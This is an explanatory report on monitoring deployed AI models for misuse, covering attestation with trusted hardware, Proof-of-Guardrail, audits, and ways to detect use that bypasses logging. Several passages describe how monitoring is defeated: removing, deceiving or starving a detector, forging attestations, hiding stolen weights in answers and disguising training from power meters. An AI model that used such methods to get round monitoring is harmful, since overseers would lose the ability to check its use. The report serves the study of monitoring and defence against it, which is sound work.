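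Employers were reading work messages long before AI. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. In 2007 the company monitored the account, found private messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. Among other failings, the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance the nature and extent of the monitoring. If an employer tells staff only that it monitors conversations "for AI safety", that notice would be a poor basis for reading an employee's conversations in a dispute over overtime.

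Some tools combine security with staff supervision from the start. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a feature, in beta, that lets a business send prompts from several Claude products to screening software of its choice. Its official purpose is data loss prevention, or stopping confidential material from leaving the company. NeuralTrust, a security vendor whose software uses the feature, advertises it as a way to catch passwords and customer data and to "Audit who uses Claude for what". The screening happens on servers, with nothing installed on employees' laptops, so they would see no sign of it there.

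Customers can also widen what a safety detector scans for, for commercial reasons. The company delight.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses, started with four categories, including harmful content and adversarial attacks. *Custom Safeguard Categories* announced that customers could define their own, such as mentions of competitors. That category is harmless in a shop's chatbot, but in a tool that employees use, it could identify people who are looking for another job.

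An employer can reduce these risks by keeping safety logs apart from personnel systems and requiring two people, one of them outside the employee's chain of command, to approve each search. An AI provider's contract could also ban other uses of the logs. But the customer controls the record of who has opened them, so the provider would have difficulty discovering a violation.

### What can limit the scope

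Publishing the categories of misuse lets customers and employees hold the provider to them. If Anthropic published a full list of the misuse EFS looks for, then used EFS to find copyright infringement that was not on the list, it would be breaking a public promise. But a list doesn't settle how broadly each category applies. "Offensive cyber capabilities" could cover only working malware, or also a student's question about passwords. Even if providers keep the finer criteria secret, they could publish examples of what does and doesn't count.

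The provider could make changes to the detector visible by signing each version, including its instructions, and entering a hash of it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Web browsers already use similar logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. Customers could see when the detector changed and check that the version in their records was the same one everybody else had. They would still have to trust the provider about what each version flags and whether the logged version is the one running. The provider could reduce the secrecy by publishing old instructions after a year, when they would be less useful to attackers.

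A provider could also have to get approval from several parties before it adds a target. Apple's two-country rule for fingerprints rested on the same idea. China has built a comparable separation into a national identity system for AI agents, described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). One government agency knows who a person is and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone.

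He and his colleagues concede that a state able to compel both agencies could defeat the separation, because it relies on institutions rather than cryptography, but they argue that the split would still leave a record of the demand in two places. For a misuse detector, the approvers might be the provider, a group of customers and an outside body, preferably not all in one country. Requiring all of them to approve changes would stop any single company or official from adding a target. It would also slow the response to a new kind of attack, so the provider would need to be able to make emergency changes that lapse after, say, a week unless the others agree.

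Expiry dates work best against new uses of old records, because nobody can reuse a deleted conversation. But Anthropic can keep flagged text beyond its 30-day limit, so the most sensitive conversations may last longest. Deletion by the provider also doesn't remove the customer's copies. A permission to scan can expire too, as the EU's temporary rules do, which forces somebody to defend it again in public. The EU has still renewed its rules, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee a narrower scope.

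Outside auditors could read criteria that the public cannot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such auditors could run the same set of conversations through every version of a detector, including some that contain attacks and some on sensitive but innocent subjects, such as union meetings. If a new version began to flag the conversations about union meetings, the auditors would know that its scope had grown. They could still miss a change made between audits, and the public would depend on the auditors' freedom to report what they found.

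### When the scope shrinks

A detector can also end up catching too little, because customers dislike false alarms and providers want to keep customers. In the earlier example, a detector caught 90 of 100 misuse sessions and produced about 10,000 false alerts. If the provider quietly made it less sensitive, it might catch 45 and produce 5,000 false alerts. Security teams would have half as many alerts to review, and the share that were real would still be 0.9 per cent. This would look like an improvement to customers, even though the detector would miss 55 misuse sessions instead of 10.

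Large customers have already had some influence over the scope of review. Anthropic discussed EFS with every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Eight members of the bank security group worked with Anthropic on "what automated review can and cannot see". Banks have legitimate reasons to limit review, including their clients' confidentiality. But Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what the review cannot see, or mention any comparable consultation with potential victims of an attack.

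Exemptions can leave some people in a company subject to weaker checks than others. Anthropic gives approved customers more freedom for security work, which defenders need. According to Anthropic, this access applies to every user on Team plans, while an administrator assigns it by role on Enterprise plans. A dishonest employee in an approved team may therefore face weaker checks than a colleague elsewhere. Companies that run their own screening through Anthropic's hooks can also exclude people by role, or use a "shadow mode" that lets every request through. A company could exempt its executives, or start in shadow mode and never turn on blocking, and its staff would have no way to tell.

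Keeping the criteria secret makes a detector harder for attackers to evade, but it also hides gaps like these from everyone else. Auditors could expose these gaps by planting the same test attacks after each change and publishing how many the detector caught in each category. The results would mean little if the provider could recognise the planted conversations.

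## Tamper resistance and remote attestation

Under both Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing, the provider or a cloud company runs the detector. When a customer runs the model on its own machine, the detector has to run there too, and the customer can interfere with it. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for whoever controls a machine to disable or alter the software running on it, or to feed it false information. An ordinary server has almost none, because its administrator can read and change every file and every program in memory.

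### Removing, deceiving and starving a detector

The most obvious attack is to remove the detector. A careful owner would replace it with a small program that sends the developer the usual "no misuse found" message every hour, and the developer could not tell from the messages alone that the detector was gone.

An owner can also leave the detector running and reword a request until the detector no longer flags it. This is much easier with a local copy because the owner can practise in private. Someone who probes a detector on a provider's server leaves a record of every failed attempt and may lose the account. Programmers fooled an early version of Apple's phone scanner within two days of its publication.

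Starving a detector means withholding its input. The owner keeps the genuine detector in place but sends the incriminating prompts to the model by another route, or gives the detector a log with those prompts removed. The detector still works correctly, but it finds nothing because it never receives those prompts.

A developer that can confirm which software is running will notice if somebody has removed or replaced the detector. To prevent starvation, the developer must also link the detector to the model so that no prompt can reach the model without going through the detector. Neither measure helps against deception, because a deceived detector is still running as its maker intended.

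### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change, even with full administrator rights. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys. Intel and AMD build them into server processors, Nvidia offers a similar mode on its AI chips, and cloud companies rent TEEs out as "confidential computing".

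Isolation alone would not help a distant developer, who cannot see whether the customer's software is in a TEE at all. Remote attestation provides a signed statement from the hardware about which software it has loaded. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a bank's server answered a prompt using an approved program, f, which contains a detector:

1. The server loads f into a TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, m. Changing a single character of f would change m.
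2. The developer sends the server a random number, n, that it has never used before.
3. The program receives a prompt, x, and returns a response, r. It also computes d, a hash of x and r together.
4. The hardware signs m, d and n with a key that the bank should be unable to extract.
5. The developer checks the signed document.

In short:

signed document = Sign(m, d, n), where m = Hash(f) and d = Hash(x, r)

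*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the last step. The signature must trace back, through a chain of certificates, to the maker of the processor. The measurement must match the one the developer expects. The number n must be the one the developer just sent, which stops the bank from presenting an old document.

Anyone who has the prompt and the response can also hash them and compare the result with d to check whether someone altered either one later. But the hardware signs whatever value of d the program supplies. The developer can rely on d only because the measurement shows that f is running and the developer knows from f's code that f computes d correctly.

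The measurement may also cover less than the reader of a certificate assumes. When a TEE protects a whole virtual machine, the measurement describes the machine's memory at launch, as Imamura (2026) explained in *Attestable Audit*. Files that the machine opens later need a separate, tamper-proof log of hashes. If a detector follows written instructions stored in a file outside the measured package, somebody could rewrite those instructions without changing m.

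### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They considered a deployer that advertises a safety check, or guardrail, on its AI agent, then skips or quietly weakens it. A guardrail is a detector that can also block what it catches. The agent's users cannot inspect the server, and the deployer will not publish the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

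In one design, an open-source guardrail sits inside a wrapper program that handles all the agent's input and output, including its calls to other software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) loads and measures the wrapper. The deployer then adds its private agent as secret data, which does not affect the measurement. For each message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a signed document covering the wrapper's code, the response and normally the message. A user can check this document against the published code without contacting the deployer.

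This design deals with both removal and starvation. Changing the guardrail changes the measurement, and if a deployer bypasses the wrapper when sending a message, the response comes back without a valid document.

To test it, the researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in Amazon's version of a TEE, Nitro Enclaves, and connected it to the messaging service Telegram. Users could ask the bot for proof in the chat. The researchers then changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The checks caught every change. These trials show that the software works as designed, but the researchers did not attack the TEE itself in any of them.

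The extra security made the agent slower:

| Task | Without a TEE | With Proof-of-Guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking content with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Responding to the same messages | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking facts with Loki | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Responding to factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Times varied widely between messages, so the percentages are rough. Producing the signed document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. A person chatting with a bot would hardly notice most of these delays, but they might add hours to the work of an agent that makes thousands of calls in a row.

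The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the smallest ordinary server that could run the agent. The difference is only about $130 a month, which would matter little to a company that already pays for the far more expensive machines that run a large model.

### What the proof does not cover

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. The clearest reason is how often the guardrail erred in their own tests. On a set of real user messages, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe ones, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were safe. A user could therefore hold a valid certificate for a guardrail that misses nearly half of the unsafe messages.

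Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest deployer, who can study the code and find wording that gets past it. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with bad advice while presenting valid proof that the guardrail ran. Users can check the wrapper only because its code is public, so in this design the deployer can always test ways around the guardrail before using them.

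The wrapper may contain mistakes of its own. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might find a way around the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions and contain no executable code. That would reduce the risk but also exclude many useful agents.

In the tests, the agent's language model and Llama Guard both ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper sent requests to them over the internet. The certificate therefore proves only that approved code called a service under the model's name, and the user has to trust the company providing the service to run the right model. A stricter system would also run the models inside the protected hardware, which requires AI chips with the same kind of isolation.

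*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype of such a system that attests both the main processor and the AI chip, using Intel's TEE and an Nvidia H100. With a small Llama model, the checks it added to each request took less than a tenth as long as the model's computation. That figure excludes the slowdown from the secure hardware itself, which the researchers measured separately.

### Detectors with secret code

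Anthropic and OpenAI keep their misuse detectors secret. Without the code, a customer cannot work out what the measurement should be and has to accept the number the developer supplies. Imamura points out that the customer can then confirm that a program with a particular hash is running, but not what the program does.

Imamura proposes to narrow this gap by running two more programs in TEEs. The first builds a program from the secret source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the built program. The second runs tests on the same source and signs the results. The customer checks that both statements refer to the same source and that the measurement matches the program now running. The customer never sees the source, but it needs the code or finished files of the build and test programs, because otherwise it would have to trust those programs without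 being able to inspect them.

A customer might ask for a test showing that a misuse detector cannot send prompts to anyone. An employee representative might want to know that the detector ignores a standard set of conversations about joining a union. The method should work for model weights as well as ordinary code, though fewer tests would be available.

So far Imamura has demonstrated the testing stage with an automatic checker for common security mistakes in a Python program. This is far from proving that a detector built on a large language model never reports on union members. A developer could also run many tests and disclose only the favorable results, so the customer would have to specify the tests in advance.

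### When the customer checks the provider

Attestation can protect either side of the relationship, but the two cases differ in who has the hardware:

| Question | Customer checks the provider | Developer checks the customer |
|---|---|---|
| What should the check confirm? | Provider's staff cannot read the prompts | Detector is in place and examines each prompt |
| Who has the hardware? | Provider or cloud company | Customer |
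| Who wrote the software? | Provider | Developer, who is also doing the checking |
| What would a cheat gain? | Customers' secrets | Unmonitored use of the model |

OpenAI has begun to offer the first kind. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model processes their prompts inside isolated hardware designed so that OpenAI's own engineers cannot look into it, and that attestation lets outsiders verify this. The service is in alpha, an early test stage. OpenAI is still adding the hardware it would need for a wider release and has given no date for one.

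Private Inference and Private Safety Processing together make up a package called Private Intelligence. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the pilot as part of a move from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems that make looking impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, as failures of similar systems have shown, but the change is real. Under a ZDR contract alone, a bank relies on the provider's word that its staff do not read prompts, whereas attestation lets the bank check part of that itself.

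A company's detectors can still check prompts that its staff cannot see. A detector inside the protected hardware could read each prompt and release only a category and a severity score, and the certificate could cover both the detector and the model. Tetali argued that tools such as encryption and attestation can support safety checks this way without routine human access, and can offer stronger guarantees than a written policy.

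The provider or its cloud company still has the machine in its building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the TEE, explicitly assumes that the customer trusts the cloud company to look after the hardware but not to operate the software. This assumption is reasonable for most customers, because a large cloud company that secretly attacked its own processors to read a bank's prompts would risk its whole business and would need help from employees who might talk.

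### When the developer checks the customer

To monitor a model on the customer's own machines, the developer has to verify hardware held by the party it suspects of misuse. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer much less protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Researchers with such access have already broken the protections of several current TEEs.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes how an attacker with their own machine can forge attestations and make work done there appear to come from a machine that a trusted organisation controls. In misuse monitoring, a developer might receive valid-looking attestations for a detector that the customer had switched off.

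A standard attestation does not reveal where a machine is. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), it also offers no evidence that the hosting site prevents physical attacks. The paper proposes matching the processor's statement with a second one, signed by the cloud company, confirming that the machine is in a protected data centre. This would help a customer checking a provider, but a developer checking a customer's own server room would learn only that the customer has physical access to the machine.

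The location of the machine can therefore matter more than whose account it belongs to. If a bank rents protected hardware from Amazon, it controls the account but cannot touch the processor, so a developer has good reason to believe the certificate. The bank could tamper with the same model of processor if it kept the machine in its own building. The AWS-operated machines that can now run Claude in customers' buildings fall in between, because AWS manages them but they are within reach of the customer's staff.

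The developer has one source of leverage over a customer that runs a closed model, because the weights would normally arrive encrypted and the customer needs a key to use them. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a design in which the key reaches the customer's TEE only after successful attestation, and the weights are readable only in the TEE's protected memory. Red Hat designed this to stop the host from stealing the model, but a developer could use the same mechanism to enforce monitoring. If the approved package contained both the model server and the detector, a customer that removed the detector would fail attestation and never receive the key.

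This would also prevent starvation as long as the TEE remained secure, because the customer would have no readable copy of the model to use without the detector. A customer that broke the TEE, however, could take the weights as well as escape the monitoring, so a developer would have a commercial reason to be careful about which customers receive its best model. A developer has no such leverage with open weights, since everybody already has the model.

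Software updates complicate attestation because every change to the detector produces a new measurement, so the developer has to keep a current list of acceptable ones. If the developer leaves old versions on the list, a dishonest customer could keep running last year's detector, with its known weaknesses, and pass every check. Removing them immediately could lock out an honest hospital that tests each update for a month before installing it. Accepting both versions for a fixed few weeks after each update would suit most customers, but attackers could also use the old version during that time.

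Attestation should still work well against ordinary employees and thieves with stolen API keys, who cannot reach the processor. It should also stop a system administrator who controls all the software but cannot take the machine apart. The exception is a company that sets out to misuse its own copy, because it can buy the equipment for a physical attack, take its time and stop its staff from asking questions.

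No system that providers sell for customer-held logs depends on this second kind of check. OpenAI did not mention attestation of customers' machines in its August preview, and it needs it less while the model runs on its own servers.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

*AMD SEV-SNP* states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Even with a genuine certificate from an uncompromised machine, a detector that flagged nothing would pass every check if the developer had approved it.

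The approved code may also have flaws that let an intruder in. In early November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside a TEE at NEAR AI, which sells private AI services, by exploiting mistakes in the approved software and its settings. Miller (2026), who described the case in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, noted that teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases since July. In those reviews, the company had warned that some controls required no password, but it missed the two flaws the attacker used.

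Public code and valid certificates help only if someone competent examines them. Miller found that the private AI services built on this kind of software had received almost no professional auditing, apart from one 2025 review of a component that several of them share. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had overlooked a weakness in the encryption of another service, Venice. OpenAI can afford better auditors than these small companies, but its software is probably also more complicated.

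A company can also advertise TEEs and fail to use them properly. In the autumn of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' models, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based services. The breached Phala server had been running in a bypass mode meant for software developers, and Miller concluded that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Moore's method doesn't rely on certificates, so it is a useful independent test of companies that issue them.

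Attestation also depends on the chip maker, which designs the hardware, writes the lowest layer of its software and vouches for the signing keys. A mistake by the chip maker or a secret government order could therefore undermine every certificate at once. With Nitro Enclaves, which Jin and colleagues used, Amazon takes on much of this role because its own software does the measuring. The LessWrong forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that users of such clouds also have to trust outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Attestation reduces the number of parties a customer has to trust, but makes the remaining ones more important.

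The certificate may not show what happened to a prompt before it reached the TEE. Bicakci addresses this problem in a system for judging grant applications, where an agency might cut part of an application before the AI model reads it. The system records a hash of the original file and a hash of the version the model received. An applicant who suspects foul play can check the first hash against the file they sent. Misuse monitoring has no equivalent of this applicant, because when a customer edits a prompt to hide an attack, usually only the attackers have the original.

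A certificate for one server does not show whether the customer ran another copy of the model elsewhere, so establishing that all use passed through the monitoring requires different evidence.

### How ready the technology is

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of governing AI models in use, including four that could prove something about a model's activity. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion. "Requires R&D" means important parts are missing and may take five to ten years to develop. The last column gives the rating against a deployer with the resources of a state.

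| Method | What it would prove | Readiness | Against a state-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | A particular model ran in a protected environment | Near-term | Partial |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Which input, weights and TEE produced the output | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced the output, by mathematics alone | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
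| Signed tool calls and agent records | The provider issued the record and nobody has altered it | Currently deployable | Partial |

Ansari blames the delay in TEE attestation more on companies' product decisions than on missing technology. The evidence dates from May 2026, when none of the four large providers in the study offered attested use of its models through its API. OpenAI's pilot has since begun to address this, but it is an alpha test with a few customers and does not yet change the rating.

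Proof-of-Guardrail comes close to the second method, since it issues a certificate for each response. But the certificates don't cover the weights of the model that wrote the response, because that model ran elsewhere, so the research rating still seems fair for the full version of that method.

Zero-knowledge proofs would suit a suspicious developer best. They let one party prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing secret data, and they do not depend on any chip maker. Even a customer who opened and studied its own machine could not forge a proof. However, producing a proof for a large language model takes far too much time and computing power for everyday use.

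Signed records are the most mature of the four methods. Anthropic signs the reasoning that Claude produces before an answer so that its API can verify the text when a customer sends it back, and Google does something similar for Gemini. If providers extended these signatures to whole conversations, customers that hold their own logs could not alter an entry unnoticed, though they could still delete one. At present the signatures mainly let the provider verify text that its own model generated. A second expert who reviewed some of the ratings rated this method one step less ready than Ansari did.

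None of the twenty methods was rated "adequate" against a state-level deployer, and seventeen were inadequate. Such a deployer can run models on its own infrastructure, outside a provider's controls, and may be able to compromise the keys that make attestations trustworthy.

Ansari rates TEE attestation as adequate against a deployer of medium ability. That may be too generous for a machine in the customer's own building, because the ratings rest on evidence from large commercial providers, whose customers cannot touch the hardware, and Imamura describes some physical attacks on TEEs as low-cost. Oddly, Ansari does not rate attestation as adequate against the weakest deployer, who should be easier to stop. The ratings are a better guide to which methods are mature than to how well attestation would hold up against a particular company with physical access to the hardware and a reason to tamper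 with it.

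## Finding model use that bypasses the monitoring

Suppose a hospital runs a licensed model on its own two servers. On the first, every prompt passes through the developer's detector and into a signed log. On the second, a copy of the same model answers prompts with no detector. The hospital sends the developer the first server's log. Every entry is genuine, and a valid attestation confirms that the approved detector was running on the first server, but the developer still knows nothing about the second.

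The log is not guaranteed to be complete, because some use of the model may bypass the monitoring. Signatures can reveal altered entries, and numbering can reveal deleted ones, but neither can reveal a request that was never logged. To find such requests, the developer has to compare the log with a second record of the model's computing that the deployer does not control.

The provider of a hosted model already has such a record. All four large providers that Ansari studied count the tokens in every request, mainly for billing. Getting such a record is difficult when the model runs on machines that the deployer rents or owns.

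### What a random check can find

Suppose 1 per cent of a deployer's requests bypass the monitoring. An inspector picks requests at random from an independent record of everything the model computed, and looks for each one in the monitored log. The chance of finding at least one that is missing is:

chance of finding a bypass = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

Here b is the share of requests that bypass the monitoring and n is the number of requests the inspector checks. With b = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance of finding at least one request that bypassed the monitoring is about 95 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent takes about 460 checks. Total traffic hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion requests as for a million.

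If the inspector draws the 300 requests from the deployer's own log, b is zero, because the sample cannot include a request that is missing from the log. The inspector would then have no chance of finding a bypass, even by reading every entry.

If a fraction b of requests bypasses the monitoring, an inspector needs roughly 3/b random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one request in 100,000 bypasses it, that is about 300,000 checks. Random checks are therefore good at catching a deployer that routinely bypasses the monitoring, but will probably miss one that did so on a single afternoon. A computer can compare two complete lists of requests without sampling, but sampling becomes necessary when each check takes a lot of time or computation, for example because the model has to be run again.

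The deployer must also hand over its log, or at least a hash of it, before learning which requests the inspector has chosen. Otherwise it could add the missing entries. Even then, a missing entry does not prove misuse, since a crash or an engineer's test could also leave a gap.

### Weights that open only in approved hardware

If a developer releases the key to its encrypted weights only after attestation, its list of key releases is an independent record of the servers that received keys. If it has released two keys to the hospital, it knows about both servers and expects a log from each.

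A dishonest owner might try to copy the protected program after it has received the key. The owner might also save the program's state at noon, send forbidden prompts all afternoon, and then restore the noon version, whose log contains none of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes two research systems that address these tricks. TALOS ties each running program to a single identity so that a clone cannot run beside the original. Keyfort adds a trusted clock, protection against restoring old states, and secure updates and migration, in about 750 lines of code. The migration times the paper quotes for Keyfort are for programs with at most 16 kilobytes of state, whereas a large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes. As a simpler defence, the program could send the developer a hash of each log entry before it answers, but this requires an outside connection.

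The customer gives up little privacy with this method. The developer learns how many machines run the model and which software they have loaded, but sees no prompts.

Ansari's two studies differ on how ready attested hardware is. The September 2026 study of models in use rated it as near-term. The earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated it as still needing research before a regulator could rely on it, partly because the protected mode of AI chips did not yet cover several chips working on one task, as large models need. The earlier rating seems more accurate for a large model in a suspicious customer's building, where the hardware also has to withstand physical attack.

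The list of key releases covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether the hospital also runs an open-weight model on another machine. The list becomes worthless if somebody steals the readable weights.

### Running the answers again

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against one such theft. An attacker who controls the server that runs a model could smuggle out its weights piece by piece, hidden in the wording of ordinary answers. The defence relies on a model's answers being almost reproducible. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then draws one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The same prompt, weights and seed should therefore produce the same text.

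The system has four steps:

1. A gateway between the server and the outside world logs every prompt and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these exchanges at random.
3. It feeds each prompt and its answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. It can do this in a single pass, which is faster than writing the answer again.
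4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose.

The check has to allow for some differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2 per cent of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide information in the choice of token at positions like these.

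The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. They calculated that, with the largest model and a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, an attacker could smuggle out less than 0.5 per cent of what would otherwise be possible, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200. This limit holds whatever technique the attacker uses to hide information in the answers.

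The limit does depend on several assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues set out:

- The verification server runs its code faithfully and does not leak the weights itself.
- The gateway logs every message correctly, and nobody can alter the log unnoticed.
- The attacker cannot predict which exchanges the server will check, or manipulate the seeds.
- The attacker has no other way out, such as signalling through the timing of answers or stealing the machine.

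The second assumption is that the log includes every answer the model sends. The researchers warn that an attacker who could send answers without logging them would escape the check. The assumption is reasonable when an AI company is protecting its own weights, because the company wants the gateway to work, but it is less reasonable when the suspect is the deployer, who usually owns the gateway.

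For misuse monitoring, the method therefore tests the entries in a log. If a deployer secretly retrained the model to remove its safeguards and logged the retrained model's answers, the method could reveal the substitution. A more careful deployer could ask the approved model an innocent question and log that exchange in place of the real one, and the entry would pass because the approved model did write the answer.

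Rerunning answers also exposes more private information than counting keys, since the verification server has to read complete conversations. A hospital might accept this on an isolated server that releases only scores. Another option is to rerun the work in a data centre that both sides trust, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests for agreements between states. The method is still at the research stage. The code is public, but the tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. Neither of Ansari's studies rates the method.

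### Accounting for the chips' time

An inspector who knows how many chips the deployer has can get closer to completeness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the argument that a data centre would make after an inspector had verified its work: too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In outline:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − verified work − proven idle time

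A server with eight chips has 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the deployer accounts for 99 per cent of them, about 58 remain unaccounted for. These would be far too few to train a large model, so accounting for chip-hours works well for an agreement that limits training.

It is bad at detecting misuse. If we assume for illustration that the server generates 5,000 tokens a second, 58 chip-hours are enough for about 65,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each. Somebody planning a cyberattack might need only a few hundred.

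A hospital's server may do nothing for half the night, and the inspector also needs evidence that it was really idle. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one source of such evidence, a probe clamped around the power supply of an AI chip. The probe sits outside the machine's software, so the operator can't edit its readings. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and fitted a detector only to the permitted work, which was idling and answering prompts. The detector then flagged anything that looked different.

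The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 bouts of training hidden among ordinary answers, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the operator could make it miss training by training a model while the inspector was recording the permitted work. Adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold hid one disguised run, and the inspector got no warning. The experiment was also limited to a single chip and a very small model.

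A power meter for a whole building may also work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. An operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations by varying the amount of work in each step, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model with this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing.

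These methods show when a machine is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing, but they don't reveal any of the text. That makes them easy for a bank or hospital to accept. It also means they can't find an unlogged prompt on a machine whose declared job is answering prompts, because the chip draws current in much the same way for a forbidden answer as for a permitted one. They are more useful for checking that a machine declared idle is idle, or that nobody is retraining a model to remove its safeguards.

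### What a cloud provider can see

When a deployer rents its machines, the cloud company keeps a record of their use that the deployer cannot edit. The record covers how many chips the deployer used, for how long, how they were connected, and how much power and network capacity they consumed. Cloud companies already collect this information for billing and fraud detection, so Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as currently deployable. If the deployer's log accounts for 50 hours of work but the cloud company billed it for 200, the developer has good reason to ask about the other 150, provided the cloud company is allowed to share this information with the developer.

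The bill doesn't show what anyone asked the model. If the customer installs its own model on a rented machine instead of using a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, verifying the work in detail would require inspecting the customer's code or data. Many customers would refuse, and those that rent protected hardware chose it partly to prevent such inspection.

Monitoring computing patterns is a compromise between checking billing records and reading the text. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with about 95 per cent accuracy when customers are not trying to hide it, according to Ansari's hardware study. Later classifiers did better on undisguised work, but Kimpson reports that one classifier's detection rate fell to 43 per cent against a disguise it had not been trained to recognise. Ansari rates the technique as deployable with cooperative customers and near-term against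 evasive ones.

Cloud companies also know something about who their customers are, since they already authenticate accounts and can trace requests to them. Fuller checks, called "know your customer" after the rules for banks, would establish who ultimately owns the customer's company, who runs it and what it wants the computing for. Ansari rates these as near-term, because the checks are simple but providers would have to coordinate them. Identity checks help investigators trace an attack once a victim has reported it, and can reveal that apparently unrelated accounts have the same owner, but they don't detect misuse by themselves. They also require innocent customers to hand over personal and commercial details, which the cloud company must then protect.

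Each cloud provider sees only its own machines. A customer can rent from two companies and show the developer only one bill, or use its own computer, which appears on no bill. Under some proposals, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a limit. That could expose a large training run, but someone misusing a model may need only one rented chip for an afternoon. The problem may be growing, because a smaller model can match a stronger one if it uses more computing on each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect this to lead some malicious users to open-weight models, and recommend oversight of cloud computing as one response.

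*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find undeclared machines: inspections, the records of companies that supply data centres, satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts. Inspectors could also visit a data centre during construction to look for hidden rooms. These methods suit a search for thousands of chips in a secret building, but a server in a hospital basement would not stand out in an infrared image.

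### Mechanisms in the chip

A mechanism built into the chip would work wherever the chip went, whether its owner rented it out, kept it in a basement or smuggled it abroad. Every chip could then supply an independent record of its own computing. Ansari's hardware study compares three designs:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Current chips already count their operations, memory use and data traffic | Chip makers built the counters for debugging, and the owner may be able to interfere with them |
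| Many small locks | Thousands of tiny circuits use up an allowance as the chip works, and stop it when the allowance runs out | The circuits lie exposed across the chip, with little room for defences |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data going into and out of the AI chip | One successful attack defeats it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |

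Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring research. The study includes an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. Chips already in use would keep running without it. Gomes accepts this delay and compares it to the phase-out of leaded petrol, where new rules took years to reach every car.

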